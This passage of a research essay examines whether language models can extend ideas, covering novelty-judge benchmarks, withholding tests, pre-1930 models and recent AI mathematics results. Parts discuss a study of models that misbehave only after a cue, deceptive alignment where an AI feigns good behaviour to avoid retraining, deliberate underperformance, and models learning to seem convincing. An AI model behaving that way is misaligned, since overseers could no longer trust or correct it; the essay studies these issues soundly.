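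The fall in novelty ratings is odd, because running an experiment cannot change whether somebody had the idea earlier. Perhaps the full papers made similarities to existing methods easier to see, or disappointing results lowered reviewers' opinions of the papers' other qualities. Either way, the first ratings measured more than newness. The model is now old, and the ideas were not conceptual alignment research. But conceptual proposals may be even more likely to be overrated at first, since no experiment follows that could correct the ratings.

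### Model judges of novelty

Experts are slow and expensive, so many studies use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares ideas. Schopf and Färber tested seven models on RINoBench, their benchmark of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each idea has a novelty rating from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel), based on reviewers' scores, and the judges also received about 25 related papers per idea. The best model, GPT-5, scored 17.2 out of 100 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives all five ratings equal weight. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and none identified any of the 15 test ideas that reviewers considered not novel.

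The models' ratings differed from the reviewers' by 0.93 to 1.04 points on average. Rating every idea 3 would have given an average error of only 0.86. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that they also avoided extreme ratings.

Model judges also tend to favour questions written by models. Sinhahajari and colleagues reconstructed the research questions behind published papers and compared them with questions that GPT-5.5 wrote from the same background reading. Two experts and two model judges picked the less obvious question in each of 50 pairs.

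| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The two experts agreed on only 60% of pairs, so they are an imperfect standard. Still, both preferred the papers' questions, while both models preferred GPT-5.5's. The experts said many generated questions imitate the form of a research gap but aren't very original. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a similar bias, with AI judges rating AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones. In that study, no model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with scientists' ratings on any measure, so they explained at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings.

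A language model's verdict on which of two ideas is novel can depend more on the wording of the prompt than on the ideas. Sternlicht and colleagues paired highly rated conference papers that reviewers had praised for originality with ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only the name of a research area and one attempt. One prompt told a judge model that reviewers had found one idea in the pair novel and the other not, and asked it to identify the novel one. When the sentence about reviewers was removed, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. This shows that the judge is unstable even if some of the researchers' labels are wrong, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right.

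More elaborate judges did not solve the problem. Looking up related papers helped some models but not others. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches, did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) found that in ten of 26 pairs, a judge without retrieval rated an untested rewrite of an idea above the version that researchers had carried out. Adding retrieval did not stop this. Model judges also supplied the novelty scores for Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, so those scores deserve similar caution.

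These studies concern machine learning or science in general. Nobody seems to have tested language models as judges of conceptual alignment research, where the relevant earlier work may be a forum comment and reviewers' scores rarely exist.

Models were much better at explaining than at scoring. On RINoBench, GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the points that reviewers had made about what was already known, and under 1% of the points it made about this lacked support in the related papers. The benchmark supplied those papers, so it did not test whether a model can find them. Still, the result suggests that a model can usefully list an idea's parts and match them to earlier passages, while a person reads those passages and decides what is new.

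### Most flagged ideas could be false alarms

Even a fairly accurate judge will mostly flag old ideas if extensions are rare. Suppose that 5% of a model's outputs are extensions, and that a judge flags 80% of the extensions and 20% of everything else. Out of 1,000 outputs, it flags 40 of the 50 extensions and 190 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 230 flagged outputs, or 17%, are extensions. The share depends heavily on how common extensions are:

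| Extensions among all outputs | Flagged extensions per 1,000 outputs | Other flagged outputs per 1,000 | Extensions among flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |

If 5% of ideas are extensions, a judge that caught every one of them would raise the share of accepted ideas that are extensions only to 21%. Cutting false alarms from 20% to 5% would raise it to 46%. Adding a second judge with the same accuracy and independent errors would also raise it to 46%, but would lose eight more extensions. Two model judges are likely to make many of the same mistakes, as their shared preference for GPT-5.5's questions suggests. A search for earlier work makes different mistakes, so it is probably the better second check.

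That search takes time. A computer science professor who checked 30 pairs of ideas for Sternlicht and colleagues, citing earlier work where relevant, needed about five hours. At ten minutes each, checking the 230 flagged outputs would take 38 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000, so a mediocre judge can help decide what to read first.

The judge is much less useful for measuring how original a model is. In this example it flags 23% of the outputs, though only 5% are extensions. Someone who knew the judge's error rates could correct for this: (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.05. But if the judge's real false-alarm rate were 23% instead of 20%, the same result would be consistent with no extensions at all. Estimating how often models extend the canon therefore requires a sample of outputs that people have checked by hand, drawn from the same model and judged with the same prompt.

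## Can a model reach an idea that was withheld from it?

A search of earlier writing can show that an idea is old, but not whether a model remembered it or worked it out. To try to tell which, researchers can run a withholding test, in which they keep a chosen idea out of both the model's training data and its prompt and see whether the model produces it anyway. A model that succeeds cannot have recalled the idea, so it must have built it from other material or hit on it by luck. The idea only has to be new to the model, so researchers can choose one that people already know to be good. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model that misses the chosen idea may have produced another that is just as useful.

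### Why angular momentum counts as new

In a LessWrong discussion of his doubts about language models, the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen described a hypothetical experiment in which someone removes every mention of angular momentum from a training set but leaves in the material on momentum and on rotation. He would be surprised and impressed if a model trained on the remaining data could answer questions about angular momentum after a few examples and some time to think.

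He would be much less impressed by a model that learned the concept "red and smaller than a microwave" from two lists of objects. Anyone who can recognise red things and compare sizes can apply that concept at once, and they learn nothing further about the objects from it. Angular momentum is more useful. Suppose a 1 kg ball on a string circles at a radius of 1 metre and a speed of 2 metres per second, and someone pulls the string in until the radius is half a metre. The ball speeds up to 4 metres per second. Its momentum (mass times speed) doubles from 2 to 4 and its kinetic energy rises from 2 joules to 8, but its angular momentum (radius times momentum) stays at 2. Because angular momentum stays constant, people can use it to predict how fast a skater spins or a planet moves.

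The formula for angular momentum is also just a product of familiar quantities. It was an extension because somebody noticed that this product, unlike most others, stays constant. One reader expected a near-future reasoning model to notice the same thing if it saw several problems in which the quantity mattered. Benson-Tilsen replied that he wouldn't be very surprised either, and that his example was underspecified. Such a test would do part of the discovery for the model, because an examiner would have already picked out problems that angular momentum solves.

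He also found it unclear what to delete. Physicists now define angular momentum with the cross product, a way of multiplying two vectors, but they had studied angular momentum in detail long before anyone wrote down the cross product explicitly. Deleting the cross product might make the test unfairly hard, but leaving it in might reveal too much.

### Deleting an idea and whatever leads to it

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes a cheaper version of the experiment, in which researchers remove a result from a trained model instead of training a new model without it. They would have to remove the result itself, its paraphrases, the intermediate steps that imply it, and any chain of reasoning that leads to it indirectly. Yang calls this set the forget-closure. The model would then try to derive the result again from permitted axioms and tools. For example, researchers might remove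 a well-known algorithm for finding a word in a text, then have the model try to write an equally efficient one that passes hidden tests.

Yang reports no experiment, and present methods for removing knowledge from a model may not be good enough for one. They often only suppress the knowledge, so a little further training or a suitable prompt can bring it back. In conceptual alignment research, nobody can say where the forget-closure of a concept ends, either. For deceptive alignment, researchers would certainly delete the 2019 paper and everything that restates it. If they also deleted the treacherous turn, Goodhart's law and Arbital's article on daemons, the model would have to repeat years of human work, and its failure would be weak evidence that it can't extend ideas. If they kept all three, a sceptic could call its success a recombination.

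Some tests avoid deletion. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without the technical terms. That withholds the idea from the prompt but not from the training data, so a model could recognise the puzzle and recall the answer. Researchers at ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, have explored inventing hidden rules that the model has to uncover by designing experiments with fictitious instruments. No training text can contain those rules, but uncovering them is closer to finding a fact about a small artificial world than to forming a concept that people need.

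### Models that have read only old text

The cleanest way to withhold an idea is to train a model only on text from before anyone had it. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging AI by whether it can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) suggests testing whether a model whose training text ends in 1930 can reach later ideas, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. It also repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

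Several such models now exist. The table's figures come from their builders and from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which describe similar projects.

| Model | Parameters | Training text ends | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1914 | 0.8 billion | 1914 | 26.5 billion |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 22 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 80 billion |
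| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 54 billion |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 260 billion |

None of them appears to have made a discovery on the scale Hassabis had in mind. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) used GPT-1914 to imitate the prose of its period, and found it good at the style but less coherent than a modern model. The most concrete result on new abilities comes from a programming test in which Talkie had 100 attempts at each problem, with a few example Python programs in the prompt. All its correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places, and Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Talkie could not have recalled this function, because Python did not exist in 1930, but the prompt had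 supplied almost all of the code.

Even these models may have been exposed to later ideas. Talkie's builders filtered out documents with anachronisms, yet the model still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old books often contain introductions and footnotes that were added later. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) mentions a model trained on Chinese texts from before 1424 whose developer later found eighteenth-century editorial additions in 19% of the documents. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the standard GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900, and describes a cleaner version meant for training in discovery. Post-training can also introduce modern ideas. Talkie learned to hold a conversation partly from ratings and chats generated by two Claude models.

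Failures by these models are weak evidence too, because a model that fails to invent the helicopter may just be a weak model. Talkie performs worse than a model of the same design trained on the modern web, and its builders suspect that this is partly due to bad scans. In their experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from text produced by conventional scanning software as from the same text transcribed by people.

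A 1930 cutoff is also far too early for alignment. ChronoGPT, one of several model families that *Wieszcz-XIX* lists, might be a better candidate. It has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024, so that people can test financial forecasts on a model whose training data contains nothing from the period being forecast. Someone could give the 2018 version Arbital's article on daemons and ask under what conditions such a system would behave well during training. A good answer would be remarkable, but these models are small, so they would probably fail, and we would learn little from the failure.

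### Predicting the missing half of a safety paper

Current models are far more capable, and they haven't been trained on work published after their knowledge cutoffs. An experiment posted on LessWrong in August 2026 used such work to test seven models, choosing recent papers in empirical alignment research. For each of four papers, Claude Opus 4.8 divided the findings into separate claims and removed all but the main one. Each model then read the shortened paper and proposed between 4 and 64 follow-up experiments, with four runs at each setting. Opus 4.8, itself one of the seven models, also judged the proposals. A proposal matched a hidden claim if it varied the same factor or built the same control, regardless of the result the model predicted.

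The table gives the results with 64 proposals per run.

| Subject of the paper | Hidden claims | Best model's average | Found by any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on documents about a model's intended values | 8 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Whether models notice words that someone else put in their answers | 12 | 8.8 | 10 |
| How text about AI in pretraining affects behaviour (the study by Tice and colleagues) | 9 | 5.2 | 7 |
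| Misbehaviour that appears only after a particular cue | 7 | 2.0 | 2 |

Results varied more between papers than between models. Stronger models had no clear advantage, and Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat the newer Fable 5 on all four papers.

In the hardest paper, researchers trained models on harmless recipes mixed with recipes for poisonous fish. These models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. The tested models predicted that the researchers would vary the share of bad recipes and try to remove the effect with further safety training, both obvious follow-ups. The other five hidden claims concerned inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction asking for bad behaviour to the training examples so that the model does not learn to behave badly without that instruction. The researchers found that a cue could still bring out the bad behaviour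 in models trained this way.

Models often propose connections between lines of work, but none of them thought of testing inoculation prompting, the connection the researchers had made. In a follow-up, three models saw one of the hidden findings about inoculation prompting. They then proposed the most closely related finding in about a quarter of runs, but none reached the two deeper claims in 35 runs. Their other proposals were often sensible, such as making the fish recipes safe and all the others poisonous, which would test whether the effect depended on that particular cue. A low score therefore means that the models would have written a different paper, but not that it would have been worse.

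The experiment provides some evidence that models can work out experiments they have never read about. It provides much less evidence about new concepts, because the shortened paper already contained the main finding and many of the hidden claims were controls that one would expect a careful researcher to run.

### A dispute over memorisation

All of this assumes the models had not read the papers. To check, the author showed each model the shortened paper and asked whether it recognised the work or could recall the missing experiments. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 reported recognising the paper by Tice and colleagues, so the author marked them as contaminated and left them out of that paper's combined total.

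A reader who was building a similar benchmark objected that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 could not have memorised the disputed paper. Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, two months before the paper appeared, and Sonnet 4.6 had a knowledge cutoff of May 2025. The benchmark's author admitted reporting the wrong cutoff dates and ran a new check, asking each model four times to guess from a paper's title who wrote it. No model named any of the six people who wrote the disputed paper. Three models named four of the five people who wrote the paper on cues, but those four had worked on a well-known earlier paper, and no model named the fifth. Most other correct guesses were common surnames such as Li and Wang.

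The author concluded that the first check was poor but that memorisation did not explain the results, and promised to correct the post. The reader agreed that memorisation was unlikely and worried more about the small number of papers and runs, and about whether better prompts would have produced better answers. The reader also suggested asking models for details of a paper and comparing their answers with guesses from a model that certainly predates it. That would be a better check than asking a model what it remembers, since the two models that claimed to remember the paper could not have seen it.

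### What 64 guesses are worth

Giving a model more attempts makes success more likely but weaker evidence of its ability. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of reaching a hidden idea with each independent proposal. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 64 proposals is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. A better model with a 10% chance per proposal would succeed 99.9% of the time. The better model is five times as likely to succeed when each gets one proposal but only 1.4 times as likely when each gets 64, so a success in 64 proposals does little to distinguish them.

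The chance of a lucky match also grows with the number of proposals. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of proposals, and proposals are independent, the chance of at least one false match among 64 is 47%. Real proposals are not independent, because each list had to contain distinct experiments and separate runs may repeat the same ones, but the problem remains.

Pooling the proposals makes chance matches even more likely. Four runs of seven models with 64 proposals each make 1,792 proposals, and an idea with a 0.2% chance of appearing in each proposal would appear at least once 97% of the time. Recovering all eight hidden claims of one paper therefore shows that the models could propose those experiments, not that any model would have recommended them. The five claims that no model found in the hardest paper are more informative, because so many attempts failed. Results from fewer proposals are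 also more informative. With only four proposals, Sonnet 4.6 recovered an average of 3.2 of the 12 hidden claims in the second paper, which is hard to explain by luck.

The same problem affects more casual rediscoveries. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had three models propose better ways to train small language models, then tested the ideas by running them automatically. Without searching the literature, the models produced several ideas that closely resembled those in papers from the previous three months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed rewarding a model for giving varied answers to the same question. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed mixing the previous two or three tokens into each token's representation before every attention layer, the part of a network that relates words to one another. This resembles a component called a canon layer.

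The models produced 3,900 ideas in the main search, and any recent paper could count as a match, so some resemblances were likely. An idea may also have been public before its paper was released, through talks, drafts or related methods. Si and colleagues did not assess novelty, and they conclude only that such systems could plausibly support research at the frontier. Their examples concern machine learning in general, where a model can propose a new component without first identifying a new problem.

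### Putting a price on hints

Researchers can measure how much help a model needs to reach an idea, instead of giving it more guesses. Wen and colleagues do this with a game like Twenty Questions. The model under test asks a multiple-choice question about the hidden idea and assigns a probability to each answer. A second model, which knows the idea, picks the right answer. If that answer had probability *p*, the hint counts as −log₂ *p* bits of help, so the lower the probability, the more bits are counted. The game continues until a judge accepts the model's idea as equivalent to the hidden one.

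In an illustrative example, the hidden idea is a well-known design for image-recognition networks. The model gives computer vision a probability of 30%, so the hint that this is the right field supplies 1.74 bits of information. All the hints together supply 7.38 bits. If the model had instead picked answers at random according to its stated probabilities, it would have matched every hint with probability 2^−7.38, or 0.6%. More generally, if the total is *K* bits, the model's chance of reaching the idea without help is at least 2^−*K*. When the judge accepts an idea only some of the time, *K* includes an extra term for that.

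Wen and colleagues tested five models on 87 deep-learning papers from May to September 2026, after removing papers that a model could recall from the title. Under the stricter of their two rules for a match, the best model, Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits of information to reach a paper's idea, equivalent to the answers to 70 evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. That median guarantees only that the chance of reaching the idea unaided is at least about one in 10²¹ per attempt. Choosing at random among three models for each attempt lowered the median to 55.8 bits, which raises the guaranteed chance about 18,000-fold.

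These tiny numbers do not show that models have no good ideas. They are lower bounds, because a model could reach the same idea by many routes that the game did not follow. They also concern one particular idea among a huge number of possible ones. A human researcher would presumably have a tiny chance of arriving at a given stranger's next paper too, but the study has no human baseline.

In its successful runs, Opus 5 needed an average of 72 bits of help, including 12 to find the research field and 44 to fill in missing key phrases. Often none of the phrases it offered was right, and it needed bits for the first two letters. In one example, another model needed 11.9 bits to find the field. By 48.2 bits, it had described a shared library of skills for AI agents, with a language model checking what goes in. It still lacked the hidden paper's organising principle, a map of how the skills relate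 to one another, and needed 62 bits in total to reach it. Models thus seem to find the general area fairly easily and to need most of their help with the specific concept. If the same holds for conceptual alignment research, where the concept is often the whole contribution, the results there could be worse.

There is little sign that leaked knowledge drove the results, since the number of bits needed did not rise significantly for papers published later in the test period. Post-training made a large difference on an earlier set of 40 papers. Of two versions of the open model GLM with the same pretraining, the older needed a median of 100.6 bits under the looser rule and the newer needed 53.4. Preference training may narrow a model's answers, but other post-training can apparently help a model reach more ideas. It is also possible that the newer version had only become better at the guessing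 game.

### A test for conceptual alignment research

Nobody appears to have run a withholding test on conceptual alignment research, but forum posts would make one possible. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Choose about twenty posts that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff and introduced a concept that other writers then used. Search for earlier versions of each concept, including in comments.
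2. Write down each concept in plain words, with the reason behind it and one conclusion that it allows.
3. Give the model the earlier discussion, selected by a fixed rule, such as every post with the same topic tag in the previous six months. Remove later comments and edits.
4. Ask what important concept the discussion lacks. Allow five answers, and have the model rank them before anyone scores them.
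5. Give the same task to alignment researchers who have not read the chosen posts.
6. Rewrite all the answers in one style and have experts score them without knowing who or what produced them.

If deceptive alignment were the withheld idea, a model would pass if it explained that a deceptive AI behaves well to avoid being retrained. It wouldn't need to use any of the 2019 paper's terms, but it would fail if it only restated the treacherous turn.

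Scorers should also compare each set of answers with the concept from another post on the same topic, to measure how often a match occurs by luck. If the rate were 5%, a model would match an average of one of the twenty concepts by luck. It would match three or more by luck about 8% of the time, but five or more only 0.3% of the time.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an astronomy study, suggests two further safeguards. It ran the same question generators as if the year were 2010, 2015, 2020 or 2024. A generator that relies on its memory of later research should do worse when that research is beyond its training data. The forum test could include posts from before the cutoff to show how much memory helps. The study also found that vague questions can score well in any period. Later papers engaged with 92% to 98% of one generator's questions, although those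 questions scored only about 1.1 out of 3 for specificity. Scorers therefore need the written reason and conclusion from step 2, not just a topic.

Hints are the hardest problem to remove. Step 3 relies on a fixed rule because following the links in the chosen post would show which older ideas its author used. But the request in step 4 still reveals that a concept is missing from the discussion, which the original author had to notice unprompted. Researchers could mix in discussions that led to no new concept and let the model answer that nothing is missing. The concept may also have reached the training data before the post appeared, through drafts, talks or private documents.

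A discussion can also have several valid continuations, so a low match rate would not prove that a model cannot extend the canon. The experts should separately judge whether each answer that misses the target is still an extension. This reintroduces the difficulty of judging novelty and usefulness by argument, but only for part of the score. Some forum writers also now use models to develop their ideas, and a similar model may find a concept unusually easily if it came partly from a model.

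Finally, other writers may need a year to show that a concept is useful, and by then the model trained without it is out of date. Researchers could ask experts to choose promising concepts within weeks of publication, but they would then be testing whether a model can reach ideas that nobody has yet shown to be useful.

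## Why have models extended mathematics more clearly than alignment theory?

In February 2025, the LessWrong author Cole Wyeth wrote that language models had "never done anything important". They had proved no theorem that anyone cared about, he argued, and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any science. Demski suspected that this went too far and asked LessWrong readers for counterexamples, in a question titled *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?*

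Clear cases of a model producing a new idea were hard to find. Demski had heard of a chemist who fixed a failing synthesis step with a model's suggestion and could not find the suggestion anywhere online, but nobody confirmed the story. A Google system had listed five hypotheses, including one that a research team had already confirmed but not published. A reader then found that the team had published a related result and had apparently given it to the system. DeepMind's FunSearch had found a combinatorial object larger than any known before, but its language model's only role was to write millions of candidate programs for a broader search. When pressed for a standard, Wyeth said that proving any open conjecture in mathematics would count, as long as nobody had invented it for that purpose.

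Models have since met that standard many times. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In July, work with Anthropic's Claude Fable led to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that the announcement came within hours of a progress report by two mathematicians who had built on other people's research programme. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude. Conceptual alignment research has no comparable list of results, and the theorists who regularly try models mostly report getting nothing new from them.

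### A counterexample from number theory

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in the plane that can lie one unit apart. Erdős used a square grid, scaled so that many pairs of its points are one unit apart. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* illustrates this with the number 65, which equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If neighbouring grid points are 1/√65 apart, moving one square across and eight up covers a distance of 1, as does moving four across and seven up. Counting all directions, each point away from the edges has 16 others at unit distance. Bigger grids allow more such moves, but the number of moves grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of *n*. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does essentially better. The OpenAI model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is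 a fixed number above zero.

Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. Their paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), describes the construction as a generalization of Erdős's grid. A grid point (*a*, *b*) can stand for the number *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. In this number system, 5 factors into 2 + *i* and 2 − *i*. Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which lies at distance 1 from zero, so adding it to any point moves that point by one unit.

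Larger number systems have more of these moves. In a suitable system of degree 2*f*, a prime can split into *f* pairs of factors, and choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^*f* combinations. The factors are not always ordinary numbers, but it can be proved by counting that enough combinations still produce moves of length 1. The number of points, *n*, also grows exponentially with *f*. In a made-up example where *n* is 1,000,000^*f* and each point has 2^*f* neighbours, 2^*f* is about *n*^0.05, however large *f* becomes. The exponent in the simplified proof is far smaller, about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine, has raised it to 0.014, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA).

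Most of the parts already existed:

| Part of the construction | Earlier appearance |
|---|---|
| Points taken from a number system | Erdős's own grid, the simplest case |
| Counting argument that produces the moves | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, who needed only one number from it |
| Endless towers of ever larger number systems | Golod and Shafarevich in 1964, later used in coding theory and sphere packing |
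| Primes that keep splitting all the way up such a tower | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna |
| Fixing the primes and letting the number system grow | Familiar elsewhere in number theory, but new to this problem |

Sawin explains why people had missed the last step. The natural generalization is to pick one larger number system and take more and more points from it. Every such system gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so there was no obvious reason to try a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but considered it a "very scary dynamic" that often does not work out.

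The nine disagree about how original this was. Arul Shankar sees evidence that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if the same experts had been asked a month earlier to find a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's, although nobody had a reason to ask them. Timothy Gowers proposes measuring originality by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof, with surprising hints counting for more. Wen and colleagues later scored hints for machine-learning papers in a similar way. Here, the first hint would be "look for a counterexample", and a later one would be "try number systems of increasing degree". Gowers guesses that the whole series is fairly short, and that the 2015 proof of a related Erdős conjecture would have needed a much longer one.

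Even if the series is short, the disproof is more than a recombination, because it is a new result that overturned what most experts believed. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that four mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom, then built on it, using related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, on sums and products.

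### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn several complex numbers into the same number of others. Under the conjecture, such a map never merges any points if it never merges nearby ones. Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables. The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, and a short calculation shows that it merges no nearby points. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, independently checked the map in a proof assistant, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. The conjecture is still open in two variables.

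Finding the map is much harder than checking it. For a map of this size, about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel, while each of its three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Terence Tao therefore considers it very unlikely that brute force would find one. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, he explains the map with familiar algebra. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Three different pairs give the cubic (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3), because any of its three factors can be the linear one. If the linear factor never shares a root with the quadratic, a small change cannot swap their roots, so nearby pairs give different cubics.

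This multiplication map has too many dimensions and starts from the wrong kind of space. Restricting it to the right three-dimensional slice fixes both problems, because that slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this equivalence but has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for it. Multiplying polynomials and comparing their roots are old techniques, so the new part is the choice of slice and the discovery that it works. Tao's account is a reconstruction and does not show how Fable and the people using it arrived at the map.

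### A proof that nobody understands yet

Nobody can do the same accounting for Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, the proof-checking program, with no readable paper. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its library certified it the next day. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the written version at 60,000 pages. One number theorist says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which suggests recombination on a huge scale but leaves open what else the proof contains.

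It is also unclear how much people contributed. Torres cites a report of months of expert-guided work with Claude. *How much has discovery accelerated?* quotes an account in which an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Alpöge's own statement that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

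The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a certificate is not enough, because a proof has to be something people can share and learn from. Their view has little bearing on whether the result extends mathematics, since many theorems begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" and mathematicians can now drop that condition without understanding why it holds. It matters much more for conceptual work, where a 60,000-page argument about AI deception would be useless until somebody understood it, because understanding it is the only way to check it.

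Together these results refute the general claim that a model trained on text can only rearrange that text, but not the narrower claim that models cannot originate concepts and questions. People had posed all of these problems, most of them decades earlier, and had said exactly what would count as an answer. By April 2026 the LessWrong writer Thane Ruthenis had called the mathematics models had produced "conceptually stale". The later unit distance result makes that harder to defend, but its main new idea was still a way to answer an old question. Gowers expects AI to soon become good at building theories, forming definitions and asking interesting questions. Either way, someone who thinks models cannot extend the forum canon now has to explain what makes alignment theory different.

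### What a proof checker makes possible

The leading explanation is that people can check proofs. If a model solves an open problem once in 1,000 attempts, someone can run all 1,000 through a proof checker and read only the correct one. If the attempts are conceptual arguments and the only check is a judge that accepts 80% of sound ones and 20% of unsound ones, a reader would have to work through about 250 accepted arguments for each sound one.

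Adding judges removes only errors that the judges do not all make. If every judge accepts the same 2% of unsound arguments, about 20 of the 1,000 attempts would pass no matter how many judges there were.

Developers can also train models on whatever a checker accepts. Training on arguments that raters accept may instead teach a model to be convincing, which is how Demski explained the plausible but circular proofs he received. Wood similarly expects that in mathematics, it will often be easier for models to convince people they have a proof than to produce a correct one. Checking proofs in Lean removes most of that risk.

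Checking a proof in Lean still requires some human judgement. Before the Riemann proof appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any such claim. Does the statement written in Lean mean the same as the theorem mathematicians care about? Does Lean accept the code without errors? Is that statement what the code actually proves? And does the proof depend on a flaw in Lean's core? Computers can do most of the work on the last three, but the first needs human judgement. It was easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's library already contained an agreed formal statement of it. Agent foundations rarely has that advantage, because its researchers still disagree about which formal definition captures agency or goals.

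### Carlsmith, Wentworth and Byrnes on verification

Carlsmith argues that companies can profit from making models good at finding ideas that experiments or proofs can test. He sees no strong reason why alignment research of that kind should be harder to automate than biology or computer science, unless models deliberately hold back. Work closer to philosophy and futurism lacks those tests, and people have been worse at judging it.

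In a reply, Wentworth argued that ordinary science also depends on conceptual judgement. He had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would only reproduce both numbers. His explanation was that one experiment had measured something else, and that a researcher who trusted only measurements would never think of that. Carlsmith answered that experiments can test this explanation once someone suggests it, so it is not conceptual research as he defines it.

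Wentworth's next point is harder to answer. He can usually verify a model's claim that a theory lacks a specific key idea, but when a model finds no problem with the theory, he can't verify that nothing is missing. He reports that models have already failed to point out his own conceptual confusions. Carlsmith thought that other fields have similar trouble eliciting a model's best suggestions. Mathematics largely avoids the problem because Lean rejects a proof with a missing step, whereas an argument about deceptive alignment can omit the decisive consideration and still seem complete.

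Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, considered Carlsmith's categories a distraction from a simpler scale of how easy ideas are to verify. In science, he wrote, some people work out the truth early from indirect hints, and later evidence forces everyone else to agree, as with plate tectonics. Philosophy, in his view, has no such later evidence, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise and hire others like themselves. Carlsmith accepted that ease of verification is what matters, but counted experiments and formal methods among the main things that make verification easier. If Byrnes is right, the forum canon may contain mistakes that nobody has been able to expose, and a model that corrected one could appear to have misunderstood the canon.

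Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar distinction after the Riemann proof, saying that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Most conceptual alignment research can't be definitely tested.

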